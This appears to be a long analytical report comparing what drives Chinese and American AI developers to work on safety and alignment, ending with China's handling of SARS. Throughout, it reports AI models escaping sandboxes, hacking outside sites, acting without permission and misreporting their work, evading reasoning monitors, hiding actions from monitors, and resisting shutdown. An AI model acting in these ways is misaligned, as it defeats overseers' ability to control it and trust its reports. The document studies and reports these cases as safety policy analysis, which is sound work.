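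The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, tests Chinese models with help from an industry association, the AI Industry Alliance. In July 2025 it released evaluations of two DeepSeek models, nine from Alibaba's Qwen series and four from Zhipu, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. One model was in the safest category, three were low risk and nine were medium risk. CAICT has found serious risks but usually doesn't name the models. Officials can therefore know which company is careless without its customers finding out, so the company has less to fear from a bad result.

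CAICT added frontier risks to its safety benchmark in February 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. In an earlier report, described in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI might escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. That judgement about likelihood is defensible, but it is far from the intense fear that the argument from political control predicts.

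### How the research field grew

Chinese research on alignment is recent. In early 2022 a researcher at Concordia AI said that many Chinese safety researchers worked on robustness and interpretability rather than on how to give a system the right goals. Concordia had just organised what it called the first lecture series on alignment in China, with mostly Western speakers.

A gloomier account appeared in 2023 on an internet forum about AI risk. The writer, who lived in China, knew of one group there doing technical alignment work, and the group's founder was funding it all himself. The writer named Concordia as the only significant safety organisation, and it was then concentrating on recruiting people to the field. When he raised AI risk with his colleagues, they found it interesting and said they might change jobs if a company paid well for safety work, but they carried on with their existing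 work.

This was one person's impression, and he offered little evidence for it. He may have overlooked university researchers who described their work in other terms. But his colleagues' reaction suggests that the field was shorter of employers than of people willing to work in it. A state that wanted alignment research could have corrected that fairly cheaply, but as of 2023 China apparently had not.

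The field then grew quickly. Concordia's report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months. Eleven research groups wrote a substantial share of them. The papers' topics included making models forget dangerous knowledge, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for power-seeking.

One of the best-known groups is at Peking University, where most contributors to the survey by Ji and colleagues worked. In 2023 researchers there published a method called Safe RLHF. Ordinary training on human feedback combines helpfulness and harmlessness in one score, so a harmful answer can still score well if it is very helpful. In Safe RLHF, raters judge the two separately, and the developer trains one model to predict helpfulness and another to predict harm. The developer then trains the language model to maximise average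 predicted helpfulness while keeping average predicted harm below a set limit. Like other alignment methods, Safe RLHF works with whatever definition of harm the developer chooses.

In openly published research, the same group later found that language models tend to revert to the behaviour they learned in their original training when someone trains them further on a small amount of new text, and that this tendency is stronger in larger models. The finding is directly relevant to whether a state can rely on obedience that a developer adds at the end of training.

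Thorbecke reports that a safety laboratory in Shanghai with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic components of a loss of human control were already present and measurable.

It is hard to compare countries by counting their safety papers. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that American authors contributed to far more AI safety papers than Chinese authors did from 2017 to 2022, but most of the Chinese growth came later. Concordia's count is more recent, but no count of American papers uses the same definition of frontier safety. Papers also show little of what companies do in-house, and a method developed in China is as useful to American companies as to Chinese ones.

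### Yellow lines and red lines

The most detailed Chinese plan for dangerous models is the risk framework that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory developed with Concordia. The laboratory has used it to assess seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, deception and scheming, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, self-replication, and collusion between systems. Misuse by people features prominently, but the last four dangers concern what a system might do by itself.

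For each danger, the researchers try to define two thresholds: a yellow line that serves as an early warning and a red line that marks an unacceptable risk. A developer can release a model below the yellow line normally and keep monitoring it. If the model falls between the two lines, the developer should add safeguards and control who gets access. If it crosses the red line, the developer should stop deployment, development or both.

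A model might cross a yellow line for self-replication if it can copy its own files to another computer when asked, in a test with few obstacles. It would be much closer to a red line if it could do so against real defences and keep the copies running while people tried to delete them. Choosing the tests is the difficult part, since a model that fails may lack the ability, may have been given poor tools or may have recognised the test. The laboratory calls its boundaries preliminary. No model crossed a red line in its first round of tests, in 2025.

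The framework resembles the policies of leading American companies, which also link stricter precautions to more dangerous capabilities. But Anthropic's policy, whatever its weaknesses, covers the models that Anthropic sells. The Shanghai laboratory is primarily a research institution, and it has no power to stop Alibaba or DeepSeek from releasing a model that crosses one of the framework's lines. The framework is evidence that Chinese researchers know how to write a rule for stopping, but not that any company would follow one.

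Concordia AI helped to write the framework, runs a public platform that monitors the risks of frontier models, reports on the field in English and carries out assessments for developers. It depends on companies' cooperation and may hesitate to offend them, but its published headlines are not flattering. Its *AI Safety in China* reported that, in the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

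### Pledges

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the risks they would find intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. Zhipu did not publish a framework by the deadline. Some signatories from other countries missed it too, and Lingua Sinica complained at the end of 2025 that many frontier companies had abandoned their summit promises.

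The pledge that seventeen Chinese companies signed through the AI Industry Alliance in December 2024 covered more of the industry but required less. The companies promised to maintain safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open and support research on frontier safety. They did not have to name a level of danger at which they would stop. DeepSeek signed the pledge and released its R1 model the following month, but did not publish detailed safety results for R1 until September 2025. The pledge allowed this delay because it did not require companies to publish results before release.

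Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched around the time of the Paris summit, as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the association's main purpose was to represent China abroad, and that its founders had not set it up to test models, as the British institute does.

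In November 2026 Chinese companies contributed to a more demanding text. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which had a co-lead from the University of Cambridge, lists contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, but none from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai or ByteDance. For dangers that might be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing before deployment, capability thresholds fixed in advance, and a way for people to take over or shut the system down. These measures resemble the Seoul promises. The report nevertheless treats crime, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns, and finds that the conditions that might cause a catastrophe are still poorly understood. It carries a notice that it represents no institution's position, so it does not commit companies such as Tencent to anything.

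Private conversations that summer gave a less favourable picture. After the World AI Conference in July, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) concluded that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treated safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. Several people told its delegation that American chip restrictions made safety worse by leaving laboratories less computing power for testing. Their claim is plausible for large evaluations, but it is convenient for people who want the restrictions lifted. It doesn't apply to measures such as publishing the results of tests already done or waiting two weeks before a release, which take hardly any computing power.

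### What companies changed in late 2026

From August 2026, several leading companies went further than the law required.

| Company and model | What it did | Main danger addressed | Outside involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | Delayed the release of the weights by two weeks | Hacking by users | Selected security partners |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Removed hacking material from training | Hacking by users | None reported |
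| Tencent, Hy4 | Limited cyber training to defence and published an 81-page system card | Hacking and biological misuse, with wider tests of frontier risks | Alice and Fangcun AI |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | Paid for an assessment | Five areas, including loss of control | Concordia AI |
| Alibaba, its latest flagship | Added guardrails and kept the stronger version closed | Not specified | None reported |

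Z.ai moved first, warning on 14 August that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay releasing the weights while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which make organisations register before they can use the models most capable of hacking. Z.ai's restriction was temporary. A two-week delay gives defenders some time to find and repair weaknesses, but once the weights are public, attackers can use them for years.

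Moonshot made a more lasting change by removing cyber-related data from the text and practice environments it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general programming. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. If the score is the share of tasks completed, the precautions doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. The model still did better than its predecessor. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified the figures.

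Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit rises whenever a rival publishes a better hacking model, because Moonshot can then publish one just as good without breaking its rule. The rule stops the company from being the first to make things worse, which has some value in a race, but it doesn't limit how dangerous its models can become.

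Tencent restricted the cybersecurity training of its Hy4 model to defensive work, such as finding and repairing flaws. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company excluded material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems. Tencent's specialists concluded that the model did not raise the risk of hacking and could not meaningfully help with harmful biology. The system card that followed included outside evaluations, and Thorbecke calls Tencent the first major Chinese AI company to publish such evaluations of frontier risks.

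Tencent had been less guarded in August, when it released an open-source preview of the same model. It said the preview had helped to develop itself by proposing approaches, running experiments and learning from the results, and called this an early "recursive self-improvement loop". The model card, *Hy4 Preview*, claimed the largest improvement between generations that the company had measured. Chinese officials now warn that systems that improve their successors are one route to loss of control. By the time the November model and its system card came out, about three months later, nobody could withdraw the preview's weights.

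DeepSeek's assessment is the most relevant to intent alignment. Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the company paid Concordia but agreed not to change or block the findings. Concordia found that the model had a limited ability to self-replicate or deceive developers and showed some resistance to being shut down, and that the August version of V4 Pro was considerably safer than the April one. The report came out months after the version it assessed, so it could inform DeepSeek's next model but was too late to warn users before they adopted this one.

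By contrast, Fangcun tested a smaller DeepSeek model without money or free computing power from DeepSeek, using the same public connection as any customer, according to The Straits Times. Such an evaluator has less reason to please the developer, but it can't examine how the developer trained the model. Ideally a developer would give full access to an evaluator that somebody else pays. Global Times later ran a friendly interview with Fangcun's leaders, *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, in which they said that alignment during training was not enough and that systems also needed outside monitoring while running. Fangcun had just shown that a celebrated Chinese model sometimes disables its own shutdown software, so the interview's appearance in a state newspaper suggests that the authorities did not regard the subject as forbidden.

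### Why they changed

No binding rule required any of these measures, and the government's safety framework is voluntary, but companies may have acted because they expected restrictions. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report of 8 July that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, possibly by barring their public release. About five weeks later Z.ai announced its delay, and Alibaba has since kept its strongest model closed. If Z.ai expected a ban, it had good reason to show that a short delay was enough.

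In October the government published draft export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware, and Moonshot announced its restrictions about a week later. But Moonshot had removed the hacking material before training the model, and training takes much longer than a week. The published draft therefore can't have caused the decision to remove it, although a private warning or the reports from July could have.

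Kendra Schaefer discussed the ministry's talks on a Trivium China podcast, which described Beijing as balancing competitiveness, security risk and controllability. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, predicted that regulators would restrict very capable open-weight models because criminals would use them for hacking and some of the attacks would embarrass the Party. Political control would then lead to safety, much as the argument for a Chinese advantage supposes. But regulators would be responding to a fear of hackers using Chinese models rather than of models disobeying, and a government could address that fear by keeping models closed without aligning them any better.

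Foreign customers and governments may also give companies a reason to work on safety. Tencent chose an Israeli-American company, Alice, as one of its evaluators, which Chinese regulators are unlikely to have required. Fangcun noted that V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, an international platform for developers, in the week after its release. American sanctions give companies another motive. The people who spoke to Asia Society said that removal from American blacklists was the gesture they most wanted from Washington, and a company that hopes for that has reason to look responsible to English-speaking readers. If foreign opinion were the main reason for this work, companies would take more care over models they export than over those they offer only in China, but nobody has published that comparison.

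The timing and subject of the measures fit best with the explanation that Chinese models are approaching the frontier. Most of the measures concern hacking, and Axios described GLM-5.3 as nearly as good at it as American models. Z.ai and Moonshot could no longer truthfully say that their weights give criminals nothing new, as a company with a much weaker model could. This explanation overlaps with the others, because a more capable model also worries regulators, customers and foreign governments. A new count like SemiAnalysis's could help separate them. Capability is probably the reason if companies now publish tests only for their strongest models, but if they also publish tests for small models that pose little danger, they are more likely to be responding to rules or buyers.

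Incidents probably contributed as well. In October, before it released Hy4, Tencent disclosed that agents it was using to test other companies' models had browsed the web in ways it had not intended. Outside researchers said the agents had sought information from a service owned by Alibaba. Tencent found no sign of deliberate targeting and promised tighter limits and better monitoring. Reuters reported, in a story carried by Channel NewsAsia, that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the sandbox in which the British AI Security Institute was testing it, and that Moonshot did not answer questions about it. A model that is worse at hacking should also be worse at breaking out of a sandbox, so Moonshot's later precautions may reduce the risk of loss of control even if the company intended them only to prevent criminal use.

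There is some direct evidence that fear of losing control is a cause, though it is weaker than the evidence for the other proposed causes. DeepSeek paid someone to look for the problem and gave up the right to keep the findings secret. According to Concordia's October briefings, DeepSeek had described how it reduces reward hacking by agents, and ByteDance had set up a new safety department. Z.ai's co-founder, Tang Jie, has said that countries will have to cooperate to make self-improving AI safe. However, a company could do all of this for the sake of its reputation.

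The safety measures reported so far mostly govern what reaches the public. A company that feared its own systems would restrict them in-house, where no customer would notice. It would test a model before letting it write code or run experiments, and it would slow down a self-improvement loop rather than advertise it. To measure the effect of its precautions, Moonshot compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with a similar version that had none, so at some point it had a model on its own computers that was better at hacking. It has announced no limits on how its staff may use that version.

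## What moves American developers to work on alignment

In July 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the site where developers share models. The next month, OpenAI restricted internal use of its most capable systems. No customer had used the model, and OpenAI did not claim that a regulator had ordered the restrictions. Its decision is evidence against the view that developers in a liberal market have only weak reasons to work on alignment.

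### What the pauses cost

OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But work on customer-facing products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), so the company gave up progress on future models rather than current sales.

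The computing power needed for monitoring is easier to judge. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes about 20% as much computing power as running it. With a fixed supply of computing power, the monitored work would have to shrink by about a sixth. OpenAI's 20% is far above the 1% or 2% that Scott Alexander estimated for tests and audits, but his figure was a share of training costs, and OpenAI's applies only to the work it monitors.

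A second pause followed in September, when a research model in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI had said in August that staff should pause a run if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a highest-priority alert, so if this alert was in that category, the pause came about two hours late.

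The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they had used. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, had separately found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

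### The model OpenAI withheld

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, after tests in which the model did things it didn't have permission to do and sometimes misreported what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Both are failures of intent alignment, and the second is the same kind of failure as the city agent's when it recorded repairs that never happened.

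Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off. In this case, according to Mint, OpenAI had made the model less "lazy", so that it gave up less often when a task became hard, but this persistence also made it more likely to carry on without permission.

GPT-6.2 Astra replaced GPT-6.1 in November, nearly two months after OpenAI shelved it. According to OpenAI's system card, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, which is uncomfortably close to one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

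Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them. He may be right, but the scores alone can't show it. In December, OpenAI acknowledged that fixed tests cover only known problems and that models can adapt their answers to them, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026). The company now also monitors models in real use and uses other agents to search for misbehaviour.

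OpenAI has therefore shown that it will delay a product because of poor alignment, but it decides for itself what counts as poor. In September it had released GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards, within weeks of warning that the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did. With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Mint reports that the British AI Security Institute found the model more likely than two predecessors to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

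### What customers reward

Businesses want the agents they buy to follow instructions, since a model that exceeds its permissions would be a liability, and OpenAI advertises its models accordingly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* calls GPT-6 Astra "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company promoted GPT-6.2 as keeping closer to users' directions in documents and spreadsheets. OpenAI presumably makes these claims because buyers care about them.

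Faults also cost more when developers find them after release. In its October filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic warned that it might discover new capabilities only once a model was in use, and then have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense" (quoted in *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, The New Republic, 2026).

Some buyers are large enough to insist on better behaviour. newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* reports that five customers provided a quarter of Anthropic's revenue of more than $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. That is an average of more than $1.6 billion each, so losing one would hurt the company. However, The New Republic reports that two clients, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, account for about a fifth of revenue. Both also supply Anthropic with computing power and sell their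 own AI, so their bargaining probably concerns much besides safety.

Customers can demand only what they can observe. Users are annoyed at once when an agent gives up halfway, but they may not notice for months that an agent falsely reported repairing a pipe. Commercial pressure is therefore likely to be stronger for persistence than for honesty, and GPT-6.1 had become more persistent but less honest.

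The market also does little to protect people who aren't customers. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, The Straits Times reports, and the model that harmed Hugging Face was not for sale. Customers pay for direct alignment in ordinary work, but not for social alignment or for checks on a model that is still in training. They also can't easily tell whether a model would still obey if it became far more capable and nobody was watching. If developers do that work, it is because the law requires it, they fear the consequences of an accident, or they think it is right.

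### Courts and state laws

American law is beginning to apply some of this pressure. Anthropic tells investors that it could face lawsuits over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 and later asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Such an order would hurt OpenAI much more than a fine would.

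The state laws address loss of control more directly than China's chatbot rules do. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models in-house. China's Interim Measures do not cover in-house use.

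New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois Senate Bill 315 also addresses frontier AI. California and New York mostly require companies to write down what they do and report what goes wrong. Neither state requires a model to pass an alignment test, though China does require chatbots to pass a test of their answers.

The fines are also small. New York can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.56 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), so it took in $1 million about every 11 minutes. The laws probably matter more because they give employees, journalists and courts a written promise to hold the company to. But the laws may not last, since President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December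 2025 to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of light regulation.

### What investors hear

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the best evidence so far of how a safety-minded company presents itself to investors. On the cover, the company says it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A trust whose members have no financial stake will generally choose a majority of the board. The seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on other matters that go to shareholders.

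This structure protects the company from investors who want less safety, which suggests that the founders expected to have some. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that the public benefit duty could lead some investors to discount the stock. The protection is limited, though, because a duty to balance several interests gives the directors wide discretion to decide that speed serves humanity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and thinks the trust looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body.

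The filing also contains an unusual warning that Anthropic's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The warning is weak evidence of how frightened the company is, because lawyers list every conceivable risk in a prospectus so that shareholders can't later complain that they weren't warned. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company wrote at such length about investors' losses and so little about everyone else's. The form requires that focus, which shows what stock market investors ask about.

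Investors lose money if an accident ruins a company's reputation. Anthropic warned that mishandling AI safety could damage its brand and business, and that other developers might not take similar precautions, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. But shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, so like the company in the earlier externality calculation, they have limited interest in preventing a very large disaster. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company, so it played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. If so, it evidently didn't expect costly safety work to raise its share price.

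### What staff can do

AI companies depend on a small number of researchers who could easily work elsewhere. According to newmoney, Anthropic says its mission helps it recruit them, and warns that competition or rapid growth could pull it away from that mission and damage its culture. A company that has recruited researchers by promising safety risks losing them if it breaks that promise.

Staff can also act together. More than 1,100 employees signed a letter in July 2026, too many for any company to dismiss. But signing a letter is much less risky than arguing with one's own managers. A few months later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and denied punishing them for raising concerns. The researchers accused it of putting corporate interests above safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in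 dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of telling an outside researcher about the design of its models, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages. The three said they had never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They had been warning colleagues about new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand or control. Current models write out much of their reasoning in words, which lets people and other programs check it, and a company might gain an advantage by building models that don't.

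Outsiders can't tell who is right about the leak. OpenAI may have had a legitimate secret to protect, and the researchers may have been right about the danger. In CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the researchers predict that colleagues will be afraid to raise concerns. If they are right, OpenAI has weakened one of the pressures that might have kept it careful.

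Yet OpenAI has since let more outsiders in. On 16 November it announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. Anthropic had already agreed to give METR staff much the same access as its own employees, although it excluded model design from what employees should share. In an earlier pilot, OpenAI had redacted some of what METR could publish. Both companies now accept inspection but withhold some of the information that the fired researchers thought mattered most.

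### What founders believe

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start a company that put more emphasis on safety, and it probably exists mainly because they believe AI is dangerous. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. That dispute was about whose goals a model should serve rather than whether it would obey, but it shows that the founders will give up government business over a principle.

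The same founders weakened their best-known safety promise that month. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching precautions to the danger of each model, had committed the company to pause development if it could not provide adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the new version dropped the pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the early race model's prediction that a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows.

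The founders may still have believed in the danger when they changed position. Someone who thinks rivals are more reckless can sincerely conclude that stopping alone would leave the most powerful systems in worse hands. But every developer can say this about its rivals, and a belief in the danger that can justify both stopping and continuing does little to constrain them. The position has stayed the same since. Amodei has proposed that the whole industry coordinate its pace, and Mowshowitz reads the October filing as ruling out slowing down alone. He also reports that Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. CBS News reports that Anthropic told investors this could copy flaws from one model into the next and produce new models faster than the company can evaluate them.

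### Political direction in America

American developers also face demands about what their models say. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that developers should not favour in a model's answers. A vendor that loses its contract for breaking these terms may have to pay for the system's removal. In December 2025, the White House budget office gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules.

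A model that meets those terms is politically compliant, though the pressure is much weaker than in China. The order covers only what the government buys and requires nothing like the CAC's review before release, and a company can decline the contract and sell to everyone else. Parts of the order, such as asking models to admit uncertainty, would suit any customer. But the government decides what counts as neutral, and a company that doesn't want to maintain separate models may give the public its federal version.

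The most visible political changes to an American model came from its owner. In February 2025, users found that xAI had instructed Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation, and an xAI executive blamed an employee. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change and began publishing Grok's instructions. The antisemitic answers that followed the "politically incorrect" instruction came in July. Grok 4, released the same week, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions.

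Musk needed no law to adjust Grok's politics, and nothing in the market prevented him. An American who dislikes Grok's politics can use Claude or ChatGPT, whereas every chatbot offered to the Chinese public has to uphold the same list of values. Americans therefore have much more freedom, but the difference matters little for alignment, because adjusting a chatbot's politics teaches engineers in either country little about keeping a capable system under control.

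### Whether it would last at a losing company

OpenAI and Anthropic were rich when they made these decisions, and neither has had to choose between safety and staying in business. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI had put off its stock market listing until 2027 and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when it released GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's third quarter as a rough patch, but its revenue still grew by 45% in three months.

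A delay would be much more dangerous for a company financially weaker than Anthropic. NDTV Profit notes that Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so a company like it loses income quickly if users move to a better model. Mowshowitz gives its adjusted operating margin for the third quarter as 11%. If a delay sent a tenth of its revenue to a rival and its costs stayed the same, the margin would fall to about 1%. A company that had only been breaking even would lose about 11 cents for every dollar it still earned. Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, which would pay for a long wait. A competitor without that money would have to persuade its lenders to wait.

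Some of the pressures would weaken at such a company. Its best researchers may already have left, and it would have less to lose in court if it were close to bankruptcy. Customers would still want an agent that follows instructions, but the company might release one that followed them slightly less well rather than have nothing new to sell. State laws would apply to a large developer whether or not it was ahead of its competitors, so they are more dependable than conscience, though they require less.

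xAI offers the nearest thing to a test. In July 2025, it was far behind OpenAI in users and revenue. It launched Grok 4 the day after Grok's posts praising Hitler, and did not publish a safety report on the new model until about six weeks later. Musk is an unusual owner, so other struggling developers might be more careful. But the Defense Department did not wait for the safety report. Within a week of the posts, it announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

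## How the Chinese state has handled earlier technological hazards

If officials hide bad news about AI, the Party may be among the last to learn that its systems disobey it. China's record with earlier hazards suggests how easily that could happen.

### The argument from past disasters

The case that China handles technological hazards badly comes mainly from CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), by Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers. They conclude that AI catastrophes are disproportionately likely to originate in China because the Party is pushing AI development hard, has a record of mismanaging crises and censors information about accidents. In longer extracts posted in an online forum discussion, *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture*, they add that Chinese research funding rewards risky approaches and that earlier government drives to speed up an industry, such as the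 Great Leap Forward, ended in tragedy. They also argue that countries which think they are slightly behind take the greatest risks to catch up, as some race models predict. The forum member who posted the extracts called the report relatively hawkish but had moved towards its view.

The claim covers much more than loss of control. Drexel and Withers define a catastrophe as an event that demands the highest level of state response and that the state at first mismanages or cannot manage. Their examples include biological weapons made with AI's help and financial meltdowns, neither of which requires a misaligned system. Because mismanagement is part of the definition, a government that handles crises badly will have more catastrophes from the same number of accidents. The claim is therefore partly about how China would respond to AI failures, not only how often they would happen.

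China's own cases are better evidence of how its government handles technological hazards than Chernobyl, the Soviet disaster that opens an earlier article, CNAS's *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023). At Chernobyl, a flawed reactor, operators' mistakes and authoritarian bungling released 400 times as much radiation as the Hiroshima bomb.

### SARS in 2003

SARS, a new and often fatal form of pneumonia, appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002. According to the political scientist Yanzhong Huang in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), a team of experts sent the provincial health bureau a report marked "top secret" on 27 January 2003. It went unread for three days because nobody authorized to open it was available. The bureau then sent hospitals a bulletin, but most of their staff were away for the Chinese New Year. Secrecy rules also prevented Guangdong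 from discussing the report with other provinces, so Beijing doctors knew little about the disease when they admitted their first SARS patient in March.

It is unclear when the central government found out. Huang infers that the health ministry knew in January, because its experts reached Guangzhou on the 20th, but *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy* dates Guangdong's report to Beijing to 8 February.

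Local officials had good reasons to stay quiet about SARS. Bad news could hurt the economic growth on which their superiors judged them, and the national legislature was about to meet and install a new government. The law did not list SARS among the diseases they had to report, and until the health ministry announced an outbreak, anyone else who made it public risked prosecution for leaking state secrets. Beijing's city government hid the scale of its outbreak from the Party leadership and the public. On 2 April the cabinet, relying on a briefing from the health ministry, declared SARS under effective control.

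A retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, wrote to two television stations to say that the health minister was lying about SARS. Neither station followed up, but Time magazine published the story on 9 April 2003. On 17 April the Politburo's Standing Committee warned officials against covering up cases, and three days later the minister and Beijing's mayor lost their jobs. Within a week of the warning, the government had set up a national task force and a fund of 2 billion yuan. In late June the World Health Organization lifted its advice against travel to Beijing.

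Even this campaign distorted the figures. Huang found that when leaders demanded fewer cases, the reported number soon fell. Officials had treated the number as the goal, much as the city's agent did with its repairs.

### COVID-19 in Wuhan

After SARS, China built an online system through which any hospital could report an infectious disease directly to Beijing. *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* (Yang, 2026) describes the government's thorough preparation, which included a national exercise in July 2019 that simulated the arrival of a novel coronavirus.

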